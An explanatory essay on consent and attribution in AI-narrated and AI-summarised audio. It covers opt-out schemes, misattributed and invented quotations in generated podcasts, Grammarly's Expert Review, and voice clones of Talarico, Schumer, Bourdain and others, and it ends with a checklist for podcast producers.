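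The site also had an opt-out that authors could hardly use. Cole points out that they had to prove a story was theirs by leaving a note on their Archive of Our Own profile, at a time when the archive was offline. *Website Selling ‘AI Slop Audiobooks’ Shuts Down Following Fierce Backlash From Authors* (Wright, 2026) reports that the site also asked for the email address linked to their archive account, and that moderators of a Reddit forum for the archive's users warned members not to provide it. In the worked example, half of the objectors managed to opt out. With a procedure like this, the share could be close to zero, whatever authors want.

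Some authors had restricted their stories to logged-in users of the archive, and at least one still found their stories on the new site. The developer discovered that the collection included unpublished drafts, probably from shared documents. Whoever runs an opt-out scheme has to know what they have collected so they can tell authors what they could object to.

### Academia.edu

Academia.edu, a commercial site where scholars share papers, moved from reading texts aloud to summarising them. In *A thesis that nobody's read, narrated by someone who isn't there* (June 2025), Burnett described getting an email about an AI podcast that the site had already made of his doctoral thesis. WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works* (2025) recounts the same sequence, in which the company made a podcast before asking the author, a law librarian, whether to show it on her profile.

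This arrangement combined both defaults, since the company created the podcast without asking but displayed it on a profile only with approval. Many users didn't know about the setting that controlled creation. *AI Review of My Book on Emperor Kanmu* (Bender, 2025) is a discussion among scholars of premodern Japan. One member explained that the company had switched on "AI-enhanced Outputs" for all users without telling them, and told the others where to turn it off. Another had received an AI-written review of a paper she had never uploaded to the site.

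Academia.edu changed its terms of service in September 2025. Daily Nous' *What Will Academia.edu Do with Its New Rights to Your Name* quotes the new clause, under which anyone who created an account granted the company an irrevocable licence to use their name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness "in any manner", including in advertising. Manning (2025), in *I am No Longer on Academia.edu*, took this as a plan to generate fake podcasts of scholars talking about their own work, and he and others closed their accounts.

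Richard Price, the company's founder, replied in the comments on Daily Nous that it had never intended to sell or commercialise anyone's voice or likeness. He announced a narrower clause that mentioned neither voice nor likeness and gave the company a revocable licence to display profile information to other account holders. Two readers replied that the website still showed the old text. Price's announcement didn't change a separate clause that let the company use AI to adapt members' papers. One commenter noted that turning off the AI setting hid the results from a scholar's profile but didn't cancel the company's licence to make them.

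The protest therefore gave users back control of their voices, but not a right to be asked before the company used their papers. In December the company emailed users a notice, *Updated Terms of Use and Privacy Policy* (2025), which pointed them to instructions for opting out and treated continued use of an account as agreement. *Academia.edu Alters Terms* (2025) gives the company some credit for notifying people and letting them opt out, but points out that the terms can't override a publisher's copyright. If a publisher owns the paper a scholar uploaded, the scholar's consent isn't enough.

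According to WisBlawg (2026), by February 2026 authors could still approve the display of AI material on their profiles but couldn't revise it before it went public, though the company was working on that. The librarian wanted authors to approve its creation as well. UW–Madison Libraries' *‘Chronicle of Higher Ed’ recounts Law Library director’s challenges* (2026) reports that her podcast included a plug for Academia.edu that wasn't in her article, and that Price told the Chronicle of Higher Education his engineers were improving the tool. The Chronicle's summary, reproduced in Information for Practice's *An AI bot is making podcasts with scholars’ research* (2026), says many authors had left the platform in protest.

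Authors know roughly what a word-for-word reading of their work will contain, but they can't predict what a summary will say. If an author agrees to "AI podcasts" in general, the producer therefore can't infer much about whether the author would accept a particular summary. Asking first is more useful for summaries if the author can also hear the result before it is published.

### OpenAI's Sora

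When OpenAI launched an app for its video generator, Sora, on 30 September 2025, it initially set different defaults for people and for fictional characters. Sora produces short clips with sound from a written description. Living people who wanted to appear in videos had to opt in by recording a short clip to verify their identity. They chose who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission later. Owners of film and cartoon characters had to opt out by asking OpenAI to exclude the characters.

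Users quickly filled the app with well-known characters. Three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Sora update #1* that rights holders would get control over their characters, similar to the opt-in system for people. Companies with legal teams disliked opt-out, as forum authors did, and OpenAI changed the default for them much faster than Academia.edu did for scholars.

Opt-in had problems too. Videos appeared with the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed to take part. He went to SAG-AFTRA, and in October OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Dead public figures had no opt-in protection. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI blocked his likeness at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same. Families could opt out, but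 they had to see or hear about the videos before they knew to do so.

### Stock voices, clones and the default

These cases suggest that a producer may use a stock voice to read someone's words unless that person objects, but must ask before cloning their voice. A stock voice adds little to what the author has already made public, and anyone can get the same effect from a reading tool. A clone, however, lets its maker speak as the author, and the maker can use it for other texts too.

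The strongest case against relying on opt-out for text that is already public is that publishing a text doesn't mean accepting every later use of it, and copyright law generally requires the producer to ask. Opt-out also depends on authors noticing how their work is used, which is hardest for those with little reason to check. The forum author who found their posts on Spotify had already used the form and still had to discover the mistake themselves. Someone who left the forum five years ago is much less likely to find out. And once opt-out is the norm for friendly non-profit projects, WordStream and ao3.life can claim to be following it, since both offered to remove work on request.

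One objection to the second half is that using a cloned voice is the wrong test for requiring opt-in. Suppose a producer clones an essayist's voice, uses it only to read the essay word for word, labels it clearly and then deletes the clone. An Academia.edu podcast in an unrelated voice may do the author more damage if it contains an invented recommendation. Requiring opt-in only for the clone protects people's voices more carefully than their opinions. It also rules out some harmless clones, such as one of an author who can't be reached but had often said they would love to hear their books read in their own voice.

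This second objection is a good reason to ask before publishing summaries, but a weak reason to stop asking about clones. Listeners can compare a summary with the text, but they can't check whether a clone is used with permission, and the speaker can't verify that the producer will delete it as promised. A bad clone also does much more harm than a missing one, so the break-even weight in the table is easier to reach even if few people object. Missing an author who would have loved a clone but can't be reached is a real loss, but probably a rare one.

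The first objection weakens the rule more. Letting authors opt out of stock-voice readings, rather than asking them first, seems defensible mainly where the author has already given legal permission, as with newer posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the reading is word for word. The producer should still write to authors directly and take episodes down quickly if they object. Without a licence, the producer is relying on fair use or on a guess that authors won't mind, when it could have asked them.

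Nonlinear's main reason for not asking was scale, but the forum podcast reads only one essay and ten comments a week, and eleven messages take a few minutes to send. If two of the ten commenters don't reply in time, the producer can read the eleventh and twelfth most popular comments instead, provided their authors agree. The essay is harder to replace, so the producer should ask the essayist a few weeks ahead and have a second essay ready.

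## Showing in audio who wrote which words

Once the essayist and the ten commenters have agreed to the podcast, the producer has to make sure listeners can tell them apart without the names, punctuation and layout that readers rely on.

### What disappears when text becomes sound

Quotation marks are silent when text is read aloud, and indented block quotes often are too. In *Blockquotes in Screen Readers*, Roselli (2023) tested how screen readers, which read pages aloud to people who can't see them, handled a sentence introducing a block quote from the novelist Douglas Adams. Narrator on Windows, VoiceOver on Apple's computers and tablets, and TalkBack on Android read the quotation without announcing it. Orca, a Linux program, said "block quote" before it and "leaving block quote" after it. People using the other programs could probably tell from the introduction where Adams's words began,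 but not where they ended, so whatever the writer said next would have sounded like Adams too.

When a single voice reads two conflicting comments in a row without usernames, they sound like one person who changes their mind halfway through. Much of the confusion comes from the word "I", which every commenter uses to mean someone different. Listeners also can't see the indentation that forums use to show who is answering whom. If the podcast reads the comments in order of votes, "You have the dates wrong" can sound like a correction to the essayist when it was meant for another commenter.

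Often the only credit for an idea is a link. An essayist may link the words "the best objection" to someone else's post and then paraphrase it, and listeners will think the essayist came up with the objection. On LessWrong, TYPE III AUDIO also skips long web addresses and academic citations because people probably don't want to hear them, so if an essay names a researcher only in a citation, the finding seems to listeners to be the essayist's own.

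TYPE III AUDIO's *AI narration* criticises the Nonlinear Library for reading an article's footnotes straight after its last line without announcing them. A listener could easily mistake a quotation in a footnote for the author's conclusion.

Edits can shift blame from an essayist to a commenter. Suppose a commenter points out a mistake and the essayist corrects it without noting the change. If the producer reads the corrected essay followed by the old comment, the commenter seems to have invented the mistake.

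Irony is the hardest to recover. People often mock an opponent by exaggerating the opponent's view, and a flat reading makes it sound like their own. Some forum users add "/s" to mark sarcasm, but TYPE III AUDIO found that the Nonlinear Library's software ignored slashes, which would reduce the marker to a stray "s".

### Spoken names and second voices

The simplest way to show who wrote a comment is to name the writer aloud. If an introduction such as "The next comment is from tidewrack" takes six words and "end of comment" takes three, ten comments need 90 extra words, or 36 seconds at 150 words a minute. "Writes" is a safe verb, because a narrator who says "admits" or "claims" is judging the commenter. Someone also has to check how to pronounce the names.

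Reading quotations in a second stock voice shows where each one starts and ends without adding words. The narrator still has to name the person quoted, because the voice doesn't identify them. The two voices also need to be very different. In *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2025) ran NotebookLM's conversations through a transcription service that usually separates human speakers well. The service couldn't tell the two hosts apart, and Rettberg suspected that their voices differed only in pitch.

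A producer can also give every person a separate voice, as the pseudonymous producer of the podcast Askwho Casts AI does.

### Askwho Casts

Many of the podcast's episodes come from *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter in which Zvi Mowshowitz collects and comments on other people's views. A single narrator would have to interrupt constantly to say who was speaking. Askwho gives each quoted person their own ElevenLabs stock voice and uses it consistently, so a listener can follow an argument without hearing the names every time.

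Askwho does much of this by hand. Putting a post straight into the software gives "funky results", so Askwho edits the text first and extracts words that appear only in images. One post discussed OpenAI's rules for its models, with sample requests and examples of good and bad replies. Askwho pulled out the requests and replies, gave each kind its own voice and put them in a logical order. The reading of one book review lasts two hours and 38 minutes. Askwho calls ElevenLabs "shockingly expensive" and asks listeners to subscribe to help cover the cost.

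Askwho's *Launching Askwho Casts Pro* introduces an automated version that turns a link into an episode on the customer's private feed. It costs $9 for about 200 minutes of audio. The service reads quotations in a different voice, but it picks the voices at random and separates speakers only when it can identify them. Reading a quotation in the wrong speaker's voice could mislead people more than using a single voice throughout, because listeners to a full cast rely on the voices to know who is speaking.

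Even when the software gets every speaker right, the choice of voice gives listeners an impression of the speaker. In the essay *Ferrer, Pilar, and Me* (2025), Askwho describes two stock voices. Ferrer is gravelly and world-weary, and when he reads about cognitive biases "you believe him". Pilar is young and "almost relentlessly chipper". Askwho points out that Ferrer hasn't earned his weariness, since he has never lived. But a producer who has Ferrer read one side of an argument and Pilar the other makes Ferrer's side sound decades more experienced.

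The choice of voice can also favour the main author over the people quoted. Askwho likes the "World Weary and Wise" quality of Mowshowitz's voice, especially when the newsletter quotes people saying fairly ridiculous things. That tone may suit Mowshowitz's opinion of them, but it makes the narrator sound tired of them while still reading their words. In the long book review, Askwho gave "Nate", evidently the book's author, Nate Silver, a voice created for devils who deal in contracts in *Planecrash*, a work of online fiction. This was probably a private joke, but some listeners had already heard the devils and may have associated Nate with them.

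A voice's sex and accent are even riskier choices when the author uses a pseudonym. If the producer gives "tidewrack" a man's voice, listeners will assume tidewrack is a man, which could misdescribe the commenter or reveal something they preferred to keep private. Giving a foreign accent to the only commenter who disagrees with the essay could make the disagreement sound like an outsider's.

A single narrator also misrepresents people, because every voice has an accent and usually sounds male or female. But listeners know that a narrator is reading other people's words. When a full cast gives each person a separate voice, it is natural to hear that voice as a depiction of that person.

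Authors could choose the voice that reads their words. In *Would you prefer an US English narrator?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the people running the narrations polled listeners about the narrator's accent and sex. Someone suggested letting each author decide, and the reply was that this was a nice idea but would raise costs quite a lot. If a weekly podcast's producers already write to eleven authors, they can attach a few voice samples to the same message. Cloning each author's own voice would avoid guessing which voice suits them, but it needs separate consent.

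For the forum podcast, one narrator who names each commenter and a second voice for quotations should be enough. Listeners would find it hard to remember ten voices for ten commenters, especially as most of the commenters will never appear again. Giving each person a separate voice makes more sense when the same people speak repeatedly.

### Summaries and invented conversations

These remedies assume that the words belong to the people named. When software writes a summary or a conversation, it can clearly credit people with words that aren't theirs.

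Academia.edu turned an article by the law librarian Bonnie Shucha into a podcast before asking her. According to UW–Madison Libraries, the software cut 41 pages to five minutes. Shucha wrote on WisBlawg that the podcast missed most of her main themes and picked out a few scattered points. She had recommended sharing work on social media, and the podcast added the example of "platforms like, oh, you know, Academia.edu—a little plug there". In a later post there, she wrote that the podcast had also mischaracterised her arguments.

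The podcast also introduced its host as Richard Price, the company's chief executive, and didn't disclose that AI had made it. Some listeners might have taken the plug for Price's own aside. Shucha felt that the podcast was putting words into her mouth, understandably, because the plug followed a recommendation she really had made. The software had written the plug, so it was wrong to attribute it to either of them.

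Shucha then gave the same article to NotebookLM, which covered all the major themes coherently and engagingly. She was well placed to judge the two versions, but she tested only one article and knew which tool had made each podcast. Her comparison shows that a summary doesn't have to be as bad as the first one, but it doesn't show how often NotebookLM gets things right.

Rettberg's experiments with NotebookLM are less encouraging. A blog post about rap, written in African American Vernacular English, said that one performer "aint got a original bone in his body" and would never be the Beyoncé of rap. NotebookLM's hosts presented this in standard American English and broadened the claim by changing "of rap" to "of anything". When Rettberg uploaded papers from a Norwegian university, the hosts said the university was in the United States and depended on tuition fees, although most of its money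 comes from the government.

Rettberg also made 20 podcasts from a PDF of one blank page. In one of them, a host announced an excerpt and read, "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance." Another host read out part of the hidden instructions, which called for a memorable detail or quote. The software apparently invented a quotation because the template required one. Even a clearly announced quotation in generated dialogue may not come from the source.

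*The Washington Post* knew about such problems before it launched its personalised podcasts in December 2025. Tani reported that most scripts had failed the newspaper's tests, and that internal reviewers concluded further small changes to the software's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, with a warning that they could contain errors. The newspaper defended this as normal for a product still in beta (a public trial). Some of its journalists said a human colleague could have been fired for the same mistakes.

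NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reports that the app advised listeners to "verify information" by checking the podcast against its sources. Few people will do that while driving or washing up, and someone the podcast misquotes shouldn't have to depend on listeners to notice the error.

The best measurements of such errors come from scripts and written answers rather than finished audio. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) had five AI models write podcast scripts from about 1,500 documents. They used GPT-4o to score each conversational turn from 1 (entirely unsupported by the document) to 5 (fully supported). GPT-4o's own scripts had the highest average, 3.89. Across all the models, scripts based on academic papers averaged lowest, at 3.38, and those based on policy documents averaged highest,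 at 4.05.

These scores don't measure what share of statements were wrong, and they cover the host's questions as well as the expert's answers. Their correlation with human ratings was only 0.63. All five models are now old, and current ones may do better. The standard suits attribution well because it penalises true statements that aren't in the source. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a NotebookLM podcast about a 2017 research paper. The podcast made an accurate statement that mentioned ChatGPT, which couldn't have come from the paper because ChatGPT didn't exist at the time.

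The researchers also trained a smaller model to catch unsupported turns so that the scriptwriter could revise them. On 40 new documents, this raised GPT-4o's average from 4.2 to 4.4 for familiar kinds of text and from 4.0 to 4.4 for unfamiliar ones. Automatic checking helps, but someone still has to compare the script with the source.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, examined AI tools' written answers about documents on the legal fight over TikTok. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM and 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, though these figures are rough because there were so few answers. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they stated someone's opinion as fact, for example by giving a senator's view of TikTok's dangers without attributing it to the senator. Hagar and colleagues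 call this "attribution drift", and a producer who checks only names and dates will miss it.

### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

The opposite error is to put a real person's name on words that software wrote. Grammarly, a writing assistant, did this in text with Expert Review, a tool it launched for paying customers in August 2025. According to *Class Action Complaint* (Angwin, 2026), users who uploaded a draft saw "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", then her name beside comments such as "Sharpen the opening". Users who clicked on a comment learned that it was "inspired" by her. Angwin, an investigative journalist, had given no advice and found out about the tool from another journalist's article. TechRound reports that the tool also offered feedback under the name of the historian David Abulafia, who had died in January.

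Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026, on behalf of herself and a group that she says includes at least hundreds of others. She relies on publicity rights in California and New York and accuses the company of "attributing words to them that they never uttered". Grammarly withdrew the tool, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. As of June, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed coverage of the filing but not of any ruling.

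Superhuman could argue that "inspired by" told users that the advice wasn't Angwin's. Even if that argument holds on a screen, it would be a weak defence for a podcast, where the phrase goes by in half a second and listeners can't click on anything.

### One minute of the podcast

Suppose this week's essay, by Ruth Keane, is about parking charges. In the top comment, tidewrack quotes a local baker, Dana Orr, whose name appears only in a linked newspaper interview. A second commenter, mile_end, then quotes tidewrack. A single voice reading straight through would produce this:

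> Free parking isn't free. Everyone in town pays for it, including people who have never owned a car, and the people who gain most are the ones who can already afford two. Charge for parking and half of us will be gone by Christmas. We've had charges since March, and every shop on my street is still open. Gone by Christmas was a scare story. Easy for you to say. My shop has lost a third quarter of its customers, and most of them now drive to the retail park. Brilliant plan, everyone. S.

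Keane seems to attack free parking and then predict that charging for it will ruin "half of us". The next speaker says every shop is fine and then complains about losing customers. The repeated sentence sounds like a technical fault. On the page, mile_end crossed out "third", wrote "quarter", and marked the last line as sarcasm.

In the better version, the narrator names each person and a second voice reads the words in italics:

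> This is from Ruth Keane's essay. Free parking isn't free. Everyone in town pays for it, including people who have never owned a car, and the people who gain most are the ones who can already afford two. The extract ends there. The top comment is from tidewrack, who quotes a local baker, Dana Orr. *Charge for parking and half of us will be gone by Christmas.* Tidewrack answers Orr: We've had charges since March, and every shop on my street is still open. Gone by Christmas was a scare story. Mile end quotes tidewrack's last sentence, which repeats Orr's phrase. *Gone by Christmas was a scare story.* Mile end answers tidewrack: Easy for you to say. My shop has lost a quarter of its customers, and most of them now drive to the retail park. Brilliant plan, everyone. Mile end marked that last line as sarcasm.

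This version takes about 60 seconds at 150 words a minute, compared with 40 for the bad version. The producer also has to open the link to find Orr's name and check the quotation. The narrator reads "Gone by Christmas" without changing voices the first time tidewrack uses it, because a change for three words would be distracting and listeners have just heard Orr's full sentence.

### Checks before release

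1. Before generating any audio, write a name beside every sentence in the script. Quoted sentences need two, one for the person who said it and one for the person quoting it.
2. Open the links, citations and footnotes. If one of them contains the only credit for a claim or quotation, have the narrator say the name.
3. Look at the page again on the day of release. Remove anything an author has deleted, and explain any edit that makes a later comment confusing.
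4. Say whom each reply is answering, particularly if the comments are out of order.
5. Ask the authors how to pronounce their names or usernames. If each person has a separate voice, ask whether they accept it.
6. Play the episode to someone who hasn't read the discussion. Pause at five random sentences and ask who wrote each one.
7. Listen again with the text open, checking for missing words, especially "not", and for jokes that sound sincere.
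8. In a summary or generated conversation, find the source of every quotation and every opinion credited to someone. Cut whatever has no source, and restore the owner of any opinion that has turned into a fact.
9. Send the author the script of any summary while there is still time to change it.
10. Take people's names off any line the software made up, even if the line says "inspired by".

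## Reading a person's real words in that person's cloned voice

When a clone of an author's voice reads something the author really wrote, it can mislead listeners even if every word is accurate and correctly credited, because the author never performed the words. Two American political advertisements raised the question of how much this matters, and the organisation behind them defended both by saying the quotations were real.

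### The Talarico advertisement

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released an 85-second online advertisement about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In it, a lifelike synthetic Talarico faces the camera and reads his old social media posts aloud with evident pride. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, confirmed that the posts used in the fabricated footage are real.

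The clone also says things that aren't in the posts. In the transcript the NRSC published, it introduces one post with "Oh I love this one too!" and follows another with "So true, so true." The clone's six asides make up 30 of its roughly 170 words. Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that there was no evidence Talarico had said any of them.

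The committee also cut and rearranged the posts. The first excerpt calls radicalised white men "the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country". Fox News had earlier reported the lines that came before it, which recalled Black, Mexican and Asian Americans attacked in a church, a store and a spa. Talarico was responding to a gunman who had killed eight people at spas in Atlanta in March 2021. Karlis, a Texas journalist, adds that a federal report two months later also ranked white supremacist violence among the greatest threats to national security. With the opening lines removed and "So true, so true" placed after the excerpt, Talarico seems to be enjoying his own remark rather than responding to a massacre.

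Later in the same thread, Talarico wrote that as a white man he was "susceptible to the same radicalization". Listeners hear this after posts about pronouns and God, so they may not know what "the same" refers to.

Dale reports that the words "AI GENERATED" appeared in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start, then in smaller, fainter type for more than a minute while the clone spoke, and in slightly larger type for the last five seconds. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Dale he had missed the label when he first watched. Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* called it "all but invisible". The soundtrack never mentions AI. A narrator calls the performance a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end, and someone listening without watching would have no other clue that the voice was cloned.

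A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that these were "Talarico's real words" and that the committee had only visualised them, but had no comment on the invented asides. Farid replied that even if the posts were real, "seeing the candidate read them lands differently" and could reasonably count as deceptive. Talarico's campaign, which had not agreed to the advertisement, accused Republicans of using deepfakes to mislead Texans. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP’s AI Psyops* described the advertisement as, if anything, a trailer for Talarico's values. The advertisement may have helped Talarico, but it could still have misrepresented him.

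The committee could at least defend itself by pointing to real posts. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, lacked that defence in September, when his campaign had a synthetic Talarico deliver an invented sermon, according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026).

### One printed sentence from Chuck Schumer

The committee had already used the technique on a single sentence, as the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) noted. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told the news site Punchbowl News, "Every day gets better for us." Punchbowl published the remark only as text. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes the 30-second video the committee made from it, in which a synthetic Schumer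 repeatedly says the sentence and grins. A narrator then says that the shutdown is making things worse and "Democrats love it".

In the interview, Schumer went on to explain that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care and wouldn't give in to threats. Some readers may find the remark callous even in context. But the article quoted the sentence once, and readers couldn't see his face.

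The committee's spokeswoman, Joanna Rodriguez, told NPR that the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown". The committee added that pride, even though every word the synthetic Schumer speaks is authentic. Removing the asides from the Talarico advertisement therefore wouldn't have been enough to make it accurate. Farid suggested the usual alternative of showing the quotation over a photograph.

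### Readings meant as tribute or record

Other producers have used the same technique with the support of the speaker or the family, or to bring a historical record to life.

| Recording | Source of the words | Who agreed | What the audience learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roadrunner* (2021) | Three passages by Anthony Bourdain | His estate and literary agent, according to the director | Nothing, until a journalist asked |
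| *American Murder: Gabby Petito* (2025) | Her journals and text messages | Her parents | An on-screen notice |
| Imran Khan's speech (2023) | His notes, which others expanded | Khan, according to his party | A caption at intervals |
| Brown Revisited (2024) | Court transcripts, much shortened | The main speakers were dead | The makers explained their method publicly |
| So Ordered (2026) | Supreme Court opinions, lightly adapted | The podcast mentions no consent | A notice in the show's description |

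*Roadrunner* is a documentary about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018. The Week's *New Anthony Bourdain documentary controversially uses an 'A.I. model of his voice'* describes a scene in which a friend starts reading an email from Bourdain and Bourdain's own voice takes over. A New Yorker journalist asked the director, Morgan Neville, how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own email, but no such recording existed.

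Neville cloned Bourdain's voice for three lines, 45 seconds in all, according to Rosner's *The Ethics of a Deepfake Anthony Bourdain Voice* (2021). He wanted them to blend in with the genuine recordings, and they did. The Los Angeles Times' *AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain’s voice are only a taste* (2021) said that "almost nobody noticed". In The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead*, a critic who had wondered about the email concluded, "I was duped."

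Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor. Ottavia Busia, who had been married to Bourdain, publicly denied telling him that Bourdain would have approved. She later told Rosner that she remembered the idea coming up early, and that she thought Neville sincerely believed he had everyone's blessing. Written consent would have avoided the misunderstanding.

In 2026 Neville still defended the choice as a tribute to Bourdain's irreverence, according to The Daily Beast's *Director Defends Resurrecting Anthony Bourdain With AI*. But he said he would hesitate to do it again. He has never identified the other two lines, so viewers can't tell which parts of the narration Bourdain recorded.

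The makers of the Netflix series about Gabby Petito, a young travel blogger whose fiancé killed her in 2021, were more open. They got her parents' permission and showed a notice before the first reading, about 21 minutes into the first episode according to The Express Tribune. The notice said viewers would hear her writing "in her own voice, using voice recreation technology". This disclosed the use of the technology, but "in her own voice" is misleading because Petito never read her journal for the series.

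Permission didn't make the result easy to listen to. In The Independent's *Gabby Petito's parents speak out about controversial use of AI*, Petito's mother called the voice "a little off" and hard to hear. Some viewers disliked its flat delivery. If the software makes a journal entry from someone's last months sound emotionless, listeners may misjudge the writer's state of mind.

The reverse happened with Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, who apparently approved a speech in his cloned voice but didn't write all of it. His party played the four-minute speech at an online rally in December 2023, while he was in jail. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) reports that he had sent a shorthand script through his lawyers. His team expanded it into his usual style, though DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* credits the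 lawyers with that work. An early line praises the party's social media team "for this historic attempt", and listeners can't tell whether Khan or the team came up with it.

The caption accurately described the audio as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". Fortune (2024) reported that Khan's party used the clone again for a victory speech after the February 2024 election. A prisoner who can't address a rally has a stronger case for using a clone than almost anyone else. Khan's case would be stronger still if the party had published his notes.

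### The Supreme Court voices

The US Supreme Court began recording its sessions in 1955, a year after it ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*. For the ruling's seventieth anniversary, the makers of Brown Revisited had actors read the transcripts, then used software to make them sound like Chief Justice Earl Warren, the lawyer Thurgood Marshall and others. They cut 18 hours of argument to an hour and three quarters, according to AP's *Voice-Cloning Technology Bringing Supreme Court’s Brown v. Board of Education Decision* (2024).

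James Boggs, whose company worked on the project, called it a "deep true", not a deepfake, because the participants had really said these things. His defence is better than the NRSC's because Warren and Marshall did speak in that courtroom. But relatives could still hear mistakes in the voices. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence used to replicate Brown v. Board of Education oral arguments* reports that Marshall's son found one clip "strikingly good" and another "meh", while Warren's grandson remembered a much lower, gravelly voice.

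Transcripts also often leave out hesitations. Language Log's *Spontaneous SCOTUS* compares the official transcript of a question from Justice Clarence Thomas with the recording. Thomas said "uh" eight times in about 30 words, and the transcript omits them all. A fluent actor reading from such a transcript makes a halting speaker sound more certain. But listeners tend to forget hesitations quickly, so leaving them out probably matters less than adding emphasis the speaker didn't use.

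So Ordered (2026), a podcast, presents the Court's majority opinions in synthetic voices that loosely resemble those of the justices who wrote them. The opinions are in the public domain, so using the words requires no permission. The show's description includes an unusually precise warning that tone, pacing and emphasis come from the model and "should not be attributed to any individual". But many listeners will never open the description, and the resemblance encourages them to attribute the delivery to the justices, a mistake they would be much less likely to make with an unrelated stock voice.

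The team behind Brown Revisited took a different approach in a later project, On the Docket, which combines the Court's real recordings of justices announcing decisions with synthetic pictures. According to Michigan Public's *AI brings Supreme Court decisions to life* (2026), the team made the pictures slightly cartoonish so that viewers would know which part was artificial.

### Can a true quotation mislead?

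The NRSC's defence depends on the argument that Talarico chose his words and published them under his own name, so he is responsible if they sound bad in his voice. On this view, a voter who comes away believing he wrote them believes something true, and may have learned something relevant to the election.

The argument is sound on authorship. But listeners also form beliefs about how and when the person said the words, and whether they said them aloud at all. The original text may not support any of these beliefs.

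Reading a sentence aloud requires choosing which words to stress, a choice the written text often leaves open. In the parking example, tidewrack wrote that "every shop on my street is still open". If the clone stresses "my", tidewrack seems to admit that other streets have done worse. If it stresses "still", the shops sound as though they might close soon. Readers can disagree about which meaning tidewrack intended, but listeners who hear the sentence in tidewrack's own voice will think tidewrack chose the emphasis.

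Repetition turned Schumer's one remark into a boast, and timing can change what words imply in a similar way. The Talarico advertisement also mixed posts from 2013 and 2021 and had a clone of the present-day candidate read them fondly. A dated post shows what someone thought when they wrote it. Having their clone read it with obvious pleasure years later suggests that they still think so, which might be true, but the post doesn't prove it.

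A recording in someone's voice also implies that they said the words aloud. Rosner discusses a 2020 art project in which a synthetic Richard Nixon delivers the speech his staff had prepared in case the Apollo 11 astronauts died on the Moon. The text is authentic, but anyone who believed the recording would conclude that the astronauts had died.

That is an extreme counterexample to the claim that true quotations can't mislead. The false belief is usually less dramatic, such as thinking that Bourdain once read a despairing private email into a microphone. Whether that matters depends on what listeners infer from it, and they might reasonably infer that he had wanted other people to hear the email.

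### Actors have always read letters

One reply is that none of this is new. Jason Sheehan, who had reviewed *Roadrunner* for NPR, compared the clone to Sam Waterston reading Abraham Lincoln's letters in Ken Burns's Civil War documentary. Limbong reported in *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life* that Sheehan found the film creepy but not wrong. Rosner made the related point that all reading involves interpretation, and that writers give up control of how people deliver their words once those words are public.

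Both points count against the view that an author should control every reading. An actor who reads a letter badly can distort it more than a neutral clone does. But Rosner's point applies better to an essay than to Bourdain's email, which he had sent to one friend.

A cloned voice differs from Waterston's readings in whom listeners hold responsible for the delivery. They can blame Waterston if he reads a line of Lincoln's too mournfully, but if a clone of Bourdain reads a line that way, they will think Bourdain was mournful. Brown Revisited shows the difference because it began with actors reading transcripts, just as Waterston read letters, and software then covered up their voices. Davis (2024), in *AI, Voice Actors, and the Illusion of Authenticity*, objected that audiences can recognise acting in a film but can't tell where interpretation ends in a cloned voice. He imagined a schoolchild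 thinking that Marshall had sounded exactly like the clone.

Familiarity might make listeners more comfortable with cloned voices, but they could still credit the author with the software's emphasis. Sam Gregory, of the human rights organisation Witness, told Rosner in 2021 that people might soon be as comfortable with clones as with a narrator reading a letter from the Civil War. The complaints about the Petito series four years later suggest that many weren't, although complaints on social media don't show what most viewers thought.

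The objection is much weaker when the author has heard the reading and accepted it. People sign letters that assistants have drafted, and nobody thinks the signature is a lie. An author who approves a clone's delivery likewise takes responsibility for it, even though they never recorded it. Bourdain and Petito couldn't approve the readings because they had already died, and Talarico wasn't given the chance to.

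### Hearing compared with reading

In *The Sound of Intellect* (2015), the psychologists Schroeder and Epley compared the effect of hearing a text in a human voice with that of reading it. Evaluators rated job candidates as more thoughtful, intelligent and competent when they heard the candidates' pitches about why an employer should hire them than when they read the pitches. The result was the same when actors or untrained adults read aloud pitches that the candidates had written. Adding a voice to a written text can therefore change how people judge its author, even if the voice isn't the author's.

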